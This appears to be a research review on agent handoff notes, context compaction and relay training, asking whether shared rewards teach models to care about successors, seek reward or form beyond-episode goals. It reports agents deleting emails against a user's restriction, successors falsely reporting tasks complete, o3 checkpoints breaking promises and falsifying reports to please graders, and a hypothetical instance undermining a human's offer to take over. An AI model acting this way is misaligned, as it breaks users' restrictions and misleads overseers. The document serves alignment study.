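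| Plain request, writer has the full record | 3.47 | not tested | 3.47 |

Raising the length limit on notes helped up to 1,500 characters, probably because a longer note has room for observations that the writer doesn't yet understand. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. An agent can pass on evidence for a rule it hasn't worked out, and the chain with full records did this without any loss for two of the three models. But the agent can't state the rule, and in 300 characters it has to guess which observations will matter.

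The experiment did not train the models. The request mentioned a "next player", but that player's score never changed the writer's weights. The results therefore describe how existing models write notes, but don't show whether training with a reward based on later attempts would improve those notes. Such a reward might teach a writer to keep unexplained observations instead of early guesses, or to use part of an attempt for experiments whose results fit in a short note. In Sol's notes on the ten worst games, 65% of the text described events from a single game and 18% made false claims, so the notes had room for more useful content.

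### Taking over unfinished code

A coding agent's successor also inherits the files, which may make up for a poor note. To measure how much they help, KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had a Qwen model start on 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points on each: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 interrupted repositories. A successor then continued from each one with the files alone, or with the files plus a summary, a structured note, or the predecessor's complete log.

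| Successor | Solved: files only | Solved: summary | Solved: full log | Median steps: files only | Median steps: summary | Median steps: full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 53 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 49 | 33 | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 43.6% | 49.2% | 175 | 123 | 73 |

Summaries cut the number of steps (each a model action or a tool result) by 30% to 46%, but clearly raised the solve rate only for Devstral. The structured notes, with fixed fields for changed files, test evidence and remaining doubts, did about as well as free-form summaries, much as in Liu's games.

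The solve rates look high because 61 of the repositories were already fixed before the interruption, so the successor only had to avoid breaking them. Successors given only the files solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of the 110 repositories that needed more work. With the best form of handoff for each successor, they solved between 23.6% and 28.2%. For Gemma, however, notes slightly lowered the solve rate on unfinished repositories, and KC and Budathoki warn that a successor can trust its predecessor's interpretation too much.

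These results suggest that a reward of 1 for passing tests would undervalue good notes. A summary saved the Qwen successor nearly half the steps but raised its solve rate by only 5 percentage points. The good note in the two-note example raised the success rate by 50 points, so the difference in average reward here would be a tenth as large. The saved effort would count only if the reward included a penalty for each step, or if slower successors ran out of steps. An instance could therefore be able to write a helpful note but have almost no incentive in training to do so.

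### Finished payments and open obligations

Repeating an action in the outside world can do more damage than spending time rediscovering a fact in a repository. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. A second model takes over before the receipt has gone out. It must not pay again or switch to another invoice, and it must not report success until the receipt has arrived.

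In their method, a program writes this down instead of relying on the first model to do so. It compares the user's request with the recorded history and the receipts from the tools, then draws up a contract listing what is fixed and what remains to be done. For conversational tasks, a language model helps extract the remaining obligations. The program freezes the contract before the successor proposes anything, because a successor that defined its own remaining work could leave out the receipt and then count the job as complete.

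The successor then has to submit a plan for all the remaining work. The program rejects the plan if it repeats a completed payment or omits an obligation, and it allows actions that change anything only after accepting a plan. An obligation counts as fulfilled only when the real system returns evidence for it. Deng and colleagues added these parts one at a time on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5.

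| What the successor works with | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct takeover | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| Frozen contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| Contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Contract, plan and checks | 70.8% | $38.80 |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks alone from the start. The contract by itself added only 3.2 points, so a correct list of obligations isn't enough if the successor can act before anyone checks its plan against the list. The contract can also have gaps, and in an audit it contained only 62 of 68 required changes. The other six were only implicit in the request, and two of these omissions led the agent to wrongly report tasks as complete.

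This approach works even when the predecessor lacks the incentive to write a good note, because the program takes the facts from receipts. But it can't supply an insight the predecessor never had, such as the real cause of a bug.

### Who reached the state and who finished the task

Final scores also don't show whether training improved the predecessor's work or the successor's. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separates the two by using two versions of a model, one trained only by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning. Either version can start a task, and either can continue it from the point the other reached.

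In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the second model takes over when the environment confirms that the task is exactly two actions from completion, and it gets only two actions. If the first model never gets that far, the attempt counts as a failure. In TravelPlanner, where the agent collects information and writes a travel plan, the second model takes over just before the final answer.

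| Starts → finishes | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | TravelPlanner, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation → imitation | 5.8% | 20.0% |
| Imitation → reinforcement learning | 12.5% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement learning → imitation | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 58.9% |

On ALFWorld, the version trained with reinforcement learning got within two actions of success in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 13.3% for the imitation version. When both started from the same states, the reinforcement learning version finished 95.7% of the tasks and the imitation version finished 56.5%.

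The value of a good start thus depended on which model took over. Replacing the starting model raised success by 42.5 points when the imitation version finished, and by 66.7 points when the stronger version did. The start mattered more with a more capable successor because no successor could recover from a bad start within two actions. This differs from the two-note example, where a more capable successor could recover the missing facts and so depended less on the note.

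Liu and Qian passed on the complete history, so their experiment did not test notes, and neither model had been rewarded for another model's results. But the same crossed design would work for a relay, with a trained and an untrained writer each paired with a trained and an untrained reader. The summarizer swap in the CompactionRL paper varied only the writer. Testing all four pairs could show how much of SUPO's improvement comes from better notes and how much from better use of them.

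### Restrictions that disappear

Summaries lose users' restrictions even though these, unlike the rules in Liu's games, don't have to be discovered. The user states them in plain words, and the writer only has to copy them.

*Lost in Context Compaction* tests this with an agent that reviews an inbox and suggests emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The agent, which runs on gpt-oss-120b, deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize deletion, and deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the other 75. When the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so losing the text explains much but not all of the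 problem.

The researchers then placed 15 restrictions in long conversations and agent logs of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% of the restrictions survived in the summary. Of the 126 restrictions that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. Stating a restriction late in the conversation, marking it as important or repeating it usually helped, but not enough to make its survival reliable.

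There is evidence that both ability and incentive contribute to the loss of restrictions in summaries. With only 10,000 tokens of history, retention reached about 90% on one of the datasets, so length makes restrictions harder to find or easier to overlook. In long chats, even a prompt written to preserve restrictions kept fewer than 40% of them. But a small 9-billion-parameter model captured 90% to 95% of them when it read the user's messages one at a time and copied each restriction to a separate list, so recognizing a restriction is evidently easy. The usual compaction prompts cover goals, progress and next steps, but not restrictions.

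The model followed the restriction on about 54% of test questions with the summary alone, and on between 93% and 96% when the separate list was added. Since each question had two possible answers, 54% is barely better than guessing.

### When a reward protects a restriction

An outcome reward teaches a writer to keep a restriction only if breaking it lowers the score. The inbox experiment provides numbers for an example. After summaries without the restriction, the agent deleted emails in 28 of 75 sessions, or 37%. After summaries with it, the agent did so in 2 of 25, or 8%. Assume that the restriction causes this difference and that the agent's suggestions are always good. Three possible graders would then produce these average scores:

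| What earns a score of 1 | Summary keeps the restriction | Summary drops it | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, whatever else happens | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Good suggestions and no unapproved deletion | 0.92 | 0.63 | Keeping it |
| Unwanted emails gone from the inbox | 0.08 | 0.37 | Dropping it |

With the first grader, even a slight penalty for length would push training towards summaries that omit the restriction. The third grader is the most harmful because it counts the violation as progress. A test suite can do the same if the user has forbidden changes to a file but changing it is the quickest way to pass the tests. Summaries that omit the prohibition then lead to higher scores.

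The second grader has to check for violations often enough to matter. If only one training task in twenty includes such a check, and keeping the restriction doesn't affect the score on the rest, the average advantage of keeping it falls from 0.29 to about 0.015. The advantage also falls when the restriction has to pass through further summaries. If the next summary keeps it only 25% of the time, as in the inbox test, the first writer's choice changes the expected score by 0.07.

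Fidelity rewards such as SuffiCE's don't reliably fill this gap, because a rule about deleting emails doesn't affect the agent's next few actions while it is still reading the inbox.

### Training the writer and the reader

A few studies train models to write for a later reader. Training the reader alongside the writer can raise the final score while the stored record stays incomplete, a problem that *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out for long-term memory.

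Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, avoid this by keeping the reader fixed. Their agent plays text-based cooking games and carries only a 128-token summary, which a separate writer updates after every step. That length is enough, since the agent won 98.9% of the test games when its summary was built from the game's true facts. They train the writer by sampling several possible summaries, having it update each one through the following steps, and checking how well the reader would then choose its actions. The writer learns to prefer the summaries that lead to the best choices.

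Training the writer raised the share of games won from 3.3% to 10.4% when the reader needed the recipe soon after the writer had seen it. With 40 extra steps in between, the share was 1.9% with the trained writer and zero with the untrained one, which is not a clear difference. Keeping the recipe in one summary helps only if every later rewrite keeps it too, and the current writer usually dropped it within a few steps. A hand-written rule naming the kinds of facts to keep did slightly better than training in both cases, at 14.4% and 2.2%. A version of the training that scored summaries by the final result had little to learn from at first, because all six candidate summaries led to the same result for 76% of the starting points.

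*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents ACE-RL, a method that trains both sides of the handoff. One model attempts a task, reflects on the attempt and edits a short list of tips called a playbook. A fresh attempt at the same task then starts with the edited playbook, and that attempt's score becomes the edit's reward. A reflection earns the average score of the edits based on it. ACE-RL compares each reflection only with other reflections on the same attempt, and each edit only with other edits based on the same reflection. A useful reflection on a failed attempt can therefore get a positive advantage, which can't happen with SUPO's shared score.

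The table shows the average best score within three attempts, each starting from the playbook left by the one before.

| Training | Mastermind | MBPP | AppWorld | MiniSWEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the attempts only | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| PPO, next attempt's score shared by all steps | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ACE-RL | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Kim and colleagues adapted the PPO version from CompactionRL, and their adaptation collapsed, but this is weak evidence against shared credit. Ordinary PPO, trained without any playbook, also fell to zero on Mastermind and MiniSWEBench, so their PPO set-up may be the problem.

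To check whether the playbook itself helped, they also ran the trained model with every edit discarded. On MiniSWEBench, keeping the edits raised the best score within three attempts by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.04. On MBPP the difference was 0.01, so nearly all of the gain came from better attempts rather than edits to the playbook. On Mastermind the benefit disappeared after the third attempt. The edits improved the playbook on some tasks, but the reader never takes over unfinished work. Every attempt restarts the environment, so the reader can ignore a bad playbook and solve the task from the beginning.

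*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to a takeover in one respect, because two models share an unfinished solution. It trains a stronger model together with a weaker partner. In the test, the two alternated after each reasoning step. With four tries per problem, the pair reached 99.8% of the stronger model's solo score, compared with 94.3% when ordinary GRPO had trained the stronger model. But both models receive all the reasoning so far, so neither has to select what to pass on.

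No published experiment appears to have a fresh agent take over half-finished work with only a note and the current files, and then train both that agent and the note's writer on the final result. SUPO and CompactionRL come closest, but in both, the successor is told that it is continuing earlier work and always has the same weights as the writer. It is therefore unknown whether notes from a model trained this way would serve a different model equally well, or whether the model would write them as carefully for a successor it regarded as someone else.

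## What a shared reward selects for

Whether a model would write as carefully for a stranger as for itself depends on what it has learned from the shared reward. A simple argument suggests that it learns to care about its successors. When later instances in a relay succeed, training makes the earlier instances' text more probable. Instances that don't care how their successors fare will leave vague notes and half-finished edits, so their relays will fail more often, and training will make their way of working less probable. After enough updates, the remaining instances should be ones that value their successors' results.

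The argument starts from Lu and colleagues' proof that the final score enters the update for every segment. Careless instances earn less on average, but sometimes only slightly less. In Froger and colleagues' session training, for example, the contacts script would add only 0.03 to the reward. When differences are this small, carelessness can survive a lot of training.

The argument fails when it infers what instances care about from what they do, because training selects against careless notes but not against indifference that never shows in the notes.

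One could reply that valuing successors' results just means reliably helping them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, uses "motivation" in a similar sense. There, a motivation is part of a model of the AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. Even wanting a closing bracket after an opening one can count. In this sense, relay training can teach an AI to value its successors' results, at least in the situations it trained on. But the description is only as good as its predictions for new situations, and several other motivations fit the training behaviour equally well.

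### Five aims behind one note

The first instance in the TypeError case might write its note because it wants the error fixed as the user asked, because it wants the score, or because it habitually answers summary prompts thoroughly. It might regard the successor as itself and want to continue its own work. Or it might want its successors to succeed for their own sake, whatever their task.

An instance with any of the five aims would write the same note in an ordinary relay. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible in training. The essay also cautions that such motivations may not arise. Techniques such as inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, can help better motivations do nearly as well.

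The aims predict different behaviour in situations that relay training rarely includes.

| Situation | Finishing the task | Obtaining the reward | Habit of good notes | Continuing its own work | Successors' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor gets an unrelated task | Prepares little for it | Prepares if the later score counts | Writes the usual note on the present task | Prepares if it sees the new task as its own | Prepares, even at some cost to the present task |
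| The successor is a different model | No change | No change | No change | Makes less effort or avoids the handoff | No change, if it values any successor |
| Nobody scores the successor's result | No change | Makes less effort | No change | No change | No change |
| The successor is about to do something the user forbade | Warns it | Helps if the grader would still give a 1 | Writes the usual note | Helps if this was its own plan | Has a reason to help |
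| A person could finish the task better | Hands over to the person | Takes the route that scores higher | Writes a note if asked for one | Tries to keep the work | Has a reason to keep the successor on the task |

If, in the last row, the maintainer who wrote main.py offered to take over and could fix the error in five minutes, an instance that wanted the error fixed would write its note for the maintainer. An instance that wanted its successor to succeed would have a reason to make the offer look unnecessary. In the training methods described so far, no person takes over a rollout, so their rewards never favour one response over the other.

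None of these situations separates all five aims. Withholding the score singles out only reward-seeking, and only if the model believes that nobody is scoring. A habit of writing good notes and a wish to finish the task lead to similar behaviour in most rows. A program that deleted old text without asking for a summary, but let the agent keep a file, could separate those two. An instance that wanted the repair finished would use the file, while one with only a habit tied to the summary prompt would not.

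Other training also affects the results, since a model that has learned to respect users' prohibitions may warn its successor about them whatever relay training has taught it. A researcher would therefore need to compare the same model before and after relay training. The last aim is also ambiguous. An instance could want its successors to succeed only at what the user wants, which is hard to distinguish from wanting the task finished. Or it could want them to succeed at whatever they try, which is more worrying because it gives the instance a reason to help a successor against the user.

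### How one aim can spread when several earn the same

In the behavioral selection model, a way of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. If several aims earn the same reward, how far each spreads depends on how likely it was to begin with, so an aim that the AI already acts on often has an advantage.

Training can't reinforce an aim that the model never acts on, however much reward it would earn. This is the main concern of *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. The two-note example was similar, in that training was slow to reinforce a note the model rarely wrote. Summary prompts are instructions, so a model's first good summaries probably come from following instructions. According to Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other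 motivations the model might have acted on in the same context. Concern for successors would then have to displace the motivation to follow instructions, which already produces good summaries.

It could still spread by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, let $s$ be 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the factor by which selection multiplies the attempt's share, up to a common constant. The share of attempts with the trait then changes by

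$$\Delta\bar{s}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where a bar denotes an average. Suppose that the first instance acts out of concern for its successor in 20% of attempts, and that $w$ equals the chance of success. If that chance is 0.5 with or without the concern, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 20%. If it is 0.55 with the concern and 0.50 without, the average is 0.51, the covariance is 0.008, and the share rises to 21.6%.

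The concern doesn't have to cause the extra successes, since a style of working that includes it may also include running more tests. The paper demonstrates this with a small artificial policy, trained with GRPO, that chooses from a fixed set of actions. The reward depends on the action's quality, and the researchers gave some actions an extra trait that correlates with quality. Traits became more common when they correlated with higher reward and rarer when they correlated with lower reward. Concern for successors could likewise become rarer if it usually came with long notes that left less room for the work.

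Applying the Price equation requires a way to detect the trait. A researcher who reads only the text can check whether a note mentions "the next assistant", but can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same note. The paper therefore also looks at traits in the model's internal activations.

Varied training may also select for reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* describes a similar result in a toy model, where reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

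A calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that each update in which a strategy earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 1,000 such updates in a single environment, a general strategy and a local trick have both grown by a factor of about 21,000, so a general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer. If the same updates are instead divided evenly among ten environments, each with its own local trick, each trick grows by a factor of only 2.7. The general strategy still grows by 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick in each environment. This calculation ignores that the model tries a rare strategy less often, which would slow its growth.

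Training relays on varied tasks should favour general strategies over narrow tricks, but it doesn't single out concern for successors. "Leave the next instance what it needs" works in coding, web research and household tasks alike, but so do a habit of thorough notes and a wish to finish the task. In the calculation, all three would grow by the same factor, so their ratios would not change. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* raises a similar problem, that arithmetic probably generalises well too and isn't reward-seeking.

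Varying the reward scheme could separate the aims. Suppose the reward includes later instances' results in some training tasks but only the present instance's work in others, and the model can tell which is which. An instance that seeks reward would prepare for its successor only in the first kind of task, while one that cares about its successor would do so in both and lose reward whenever the effort slowed its own work. Training on this mixture would therefore favour reward-seeking over concern for successors. Whether ordinary training makes models seek reward is unsettled, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to reproduce an earlier positive result on the open model Olmo 3.

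### How far the incentive reaches

Reinforcement learning divides experience into *episodes*, and a context window looks like one. It starts with a prompt and ends with a summary, and the instance that wrote the summary doesn't continue. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a natural-looking unit like this, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, an *intuitive episode*. He distinguishes it from the *incentivized episode*, the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimizing.

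The incentivized episode depends on which consequences can affect the updates. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* gives the example of training that runs from 1 January to 1 July. Its incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update depends on anything that happens after 1 July. It can be much shorter if most of what happens in between doesn't affect the updates.

The incentivized episode runs to the end of the relay. In SUPO's web-research experiments, it covers up to three context windows for the first instance and only its own window for the last. In Seq-RL, it runs from the current task to the end of the sixth. Training therefore gives every instance but the last an incentive to look beyond its own window. A reader who mistook each window for the whole episode would miss this incentive and see any concern for later instances as an accident of training.

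Training directly rewards attention to the relay's final result, so caring about that result isn't a *beyond-episode goal* in Carlsmith's sense, even though it extends past the instance's own context. This matters for *scheming*, in which a model does well in training as a way of gaining power later, because Carlsmith's schemers need goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. A model that cares only about its relay has no such goal, although a longer relay gives it more time to act on whatever it does care about.

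Separate rewards for summaries can shorten the incentivized episode. SumOne rewards the writer for what a reader can reconstruct from the summary, so the updates don't depend on any successor's success. They also wouldn't depend on it if a grader rated each note by how much it seemed likely to help. Carlsmith doesn't count consequences that a grader only predicts, so the incentivized episode would end with the rating. But the highest ratings might still go to instances that planned for their successors.

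A grader's predictions are also less precise than results. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to bring success in three years. The company can't tell whether those actions will also cause serious harm. Similarly, a grader might predict that a note will lead the successor to pass its tests but miss that the successor will do so by editing a forbidden file. Training could then reinforce several different long-term aims without distinguishing between them.

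### Cooperating with a future self

Research on such incentives predates language-model agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning algorithm starts to influence its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

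They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner still would not learn that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and experience. A change to the training algorithm can *reveal* a hidden incentive. One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its past self. They set the algorithm to consider only the present reward, so the agent passes if it learns to defect and fails if it learns to cooperate with its future self.

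Carlsmith describes a simple case of this kind. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself (defect) or give 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperate). Suppose each day's points reward only that day's choice, and the agent cooperates at random on half the days.

| Today's choice | Points if yesterday's agent cooperated | Points if it defected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 | 5 |
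| Defect | 11 | 1 | 6 |

The average over all days is 5.5 points, so cooperation has an average advantage of −0.5 and defection has +0.5. The 10 points from yesterday are equally likely to reach a cooperator or a defector, so on average they favour neither choice. Today's cooperation adds points only tomorrow, and the update for today's choice ignores them. Ordinary policy-gradient training therefore leads to defection. Carlsmith wondered whether unexpectedly good days might reinforce cooperation early in training. They can in individual updates, but the effect cancels out on average if the choices are independent.

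Krueger and colleagues found that other algorithms sometimes learn to cooperate. Q-learning estimates the reward that each action usually brings. An agent that has cooperated for some time does so mostly on days when rewards are already high, so it overestimates the reward from cooperating. In one set of results that Carlsmith reprints, three of five agents learned to defect and the other two learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time.

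Population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, can also reveal the incentive. It compares learners after many steps, when those that acted to increase their future reward have begun to receive it. In a simulated recommender, learners trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than other learners did. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from what it had done earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

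Relay training deliberately produces the behavior that this test counted as failure. A shared reward reveals the incentive to help the next instance, which is always present but hidden by training on single windows. However, these early experiments used simple learners, and "cooperation" described only their choices, so an agent that learned to give away 10 points did not necessarily value its future self.

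Now suppose that ten days form a relay and every choice is rewarded by the relay's total points. On each of the first nine days, cooperating subtracts 1 point from the total and adds 10. On the tenth, it subtracts 1 point and adds nothing, because the next agent is outside the relay. A model that can see the date learns to cooperate for nine days and then defect. A model that valued every successor's result would cooperate on the tenth day too and lose a point, so in this case the shared reward works against a general concern for successors.

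A model that can't see the date gains 8 points on average from cooperating, so it learns to cooperate every day, including the last. It would then keep helping successors in deployment, where the relay has no fixed end, even if none of its goals extended that far. MEM1's agent sees how many turns remain, so it could learn to stop preparing near the end. If nothing marks the sixth task in Seq-RL as the last, that model can't learn to treat it differently.

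The shared reward also doesn't extend to every copy of the same weights. In GRPO, for instance, eight copies may attempt the same task in parallel. If one could leave a hint for another, and the hint raised the number of successes from two to three, the helper's advantage would fall from 1.73 to 1.29 if it succeeded, and from −0.58 to −0.77 if it failed, because the other copy's success raises the group's mean. Parallel attempts normally run in separate environments, so this problem rarely arises, but the shared reward doesn't train a model to favour its copies in general.

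Conversely, a shared reward can cover instances with different weights. In PARL, the orchestrator gets credit for its sub-agents' results, although its weights change during training and theirs stay fixed. For an earlier instance to get credit for a later instance's results, it must be able to affect them and the reward must count them, but the two instances need not share an identity.

Selection outside the main training updates can extend the incentive beyond a single training session. If developers train several models on six-task sessions and keep the one that does best over 40 tasks, they favour models that prepare for tasks beyond the sixth. Carlsmith expects such outer selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. A choice among a few finished models conveys far less information than thousands of training updates.

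### Aims that outlast the relay

Relay training might also produce aims that continue after the relay ends. Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* gives one reason to expect this, which is that goals don't usually come with time limits. A model that learns to solve a mathematics problem in the five minutes it is given may still have the goal of solving it after the time is up. Similarly, the goal of fixing a TypeError doesn't specify that it must be fixed before the last permitted summary. Making the model indifferent to everything after that summary might take additional training.

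The main reply is that training penalizes such an aim whenever pursuing it lowers reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model could spend its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. This might make an eventual solution more likely, but the model would score nothing. Developers can also offer the model chances to give up present reward for later gains, then train it to refuse them. This works best before the model understands the training process, since afterward it might refuse for strategic reasons.

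The reply is weaker than it sounds for relays. An ordinary compaction relay ends when someone submits the answer, and it offers almost no chance to give up that answer for a later benefit. An aim with no time limit can survive training because it never lowers the reward. Training on sessions includes more such chances, but a penalty on the last task teaches the model little about time limits if it can't recognise that task as the last.

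Longer training episodes might also make lasting aims more likely by building the skills those aims require. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained over a month would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. Relay training gives a model this kind of practice, because the model has to plan work that it won't finish in its present context. If an aim that outlasted the relay appeared, the model would already know how to pursue it through notes and files.

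But a month is still a limited period, and no update can depend on what happens after training ends, so the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies to a month as much as to five minutes. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained over longer periods is more likely to drop time limits, but he says he can't justify this intuition. It isn't clear, for instance, that "five minutes" is a simpler limit for a model to learn than "a month". The argument from skills seems sound, but it concerns what the model could do with a lasting aim and gives much less reason to expect the model to have one.

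Models may also measure time differently from people. During training, the natural units are tokens, turns or context windows, while Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time. If a user leaves a coding agent's summary unopened for a week and then asks it to continue, an aim limited to four context windows would last far longer than any training relay. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely. But a model can have an aim that needs no time limit. A model that cares only that its note is accurate has no stake in what anyone does with the note.

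Human history offers a further argument that models might develop lasting aims. Evolution never selected for concern about events a trillion years away, yet some people came to care about them after reflecting on their values. A model with many loosely connected habits of helping successors might similarly decide that it wants all future instances to do well. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this example because many people never reflect in this way, and some who do still choose short-term goals. He also worries that researchers who care about the very distant future may assume that any rational mind would do the same.

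Finally, training might extend a model's aims because a lasting aim would give it a strategic reason to score well. But gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and each step has to increase the reward. If an instance already does all it can to raise the final score, extending its concern slightly past the end of the relay earns nothing extra. Carlsmith compares this to looking for a tiny change in the brain that would turn someone who mostly wants time with family into someone devoted to the distant future. Such a change seems unlikely. He adds, though, that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, since people once thought eyes could not have evolved.

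## What experiments show about the aims of trained models

No published study appears to have directly tested whether relay training makes a model value its successors. Such a test could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same boundaries between instances, but give only one copy's early instances credit for later results. Researchers would then put both copies in a situation that training never included, where an instance has to give something up to help its successor, and compare how much each copy gives up.

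Froger and colleagues trained a suitable pair of models, one with downstream credit and one without, but compared them on success rates and token use. Those measures can't show which of the five aims a model has, because a model with any of them could do well.

### When the reward reaches further

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares models trained on rewards with different time horizons. It matches their behaviour against known algorithms, including one that plans for the final outcome and one that plans a single step ahead. Models rewarded for the outcome behaved most like the far-sighted algorithm, and models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like the short-sighted one. Some models also got intermediate rewards that left the best strategy unchanged, and they stayed far-sighted. This controlled comparison confirms that extending credit changes what a model does. But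 all the steps belong to the model's own task, so all five aims would lead to the same behaviour.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives another reason for caution about relying on what a model writes in its reasoning. Its agent, based on Qwen3.8, buys stock each morning for a simulated business, and running out of stock drives customers away later. In training, every decision over 5 to 30 mornings shared one reward, which depended on whether the final result beat a reference. After four updates, the agent more consistently kept its commitments to protect customers. Its reasoning recognised the effects of running out 84.7% of the time before training and 85.6% afterwards, so training seems to have changed mainly whether the agent acted on those effects.

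Profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who looked only at a model's statements about its successors could miss a change in how it treats them.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test that can distinguish one of the five aims, obtaining the reward, from the others. A model that wants a high score behaves like one that wants what the user wants, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured how much its behaviour shifted to match.

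The researchers planted the beliefs by fine-tuning, because a model may treat a grader's preference in its prompt as a test. In one example, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. These described what graders and people prefer but not how AI models respond, so the trained model had no behaviour to imitate.

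Planting a single belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing more of them. It may want the reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues therefore planted opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of solutions in which these two copies use comprehensions, the measure is

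$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a style is already very common or very rare.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

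On average over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, while preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a test involving a promise, but evidence from two other tests was mixed.

The promise test also allowed a comparison on honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't complete its coding task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while in the other, these preferences are reversed.

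| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. So by default it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. A second test, in which the model can falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

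### What the grader test can separate

This is a controlled comparison of beliefs within each checkpoint, but the conclusion that reinforcement learning caused the growth is an inference from one run of one model. Later checkpoints might, for instance, have absorbed the documents better. That would enlarge an existing preference for the grader and leave preferences near zero unchanged, so the flat results for the other authorities don't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the change.

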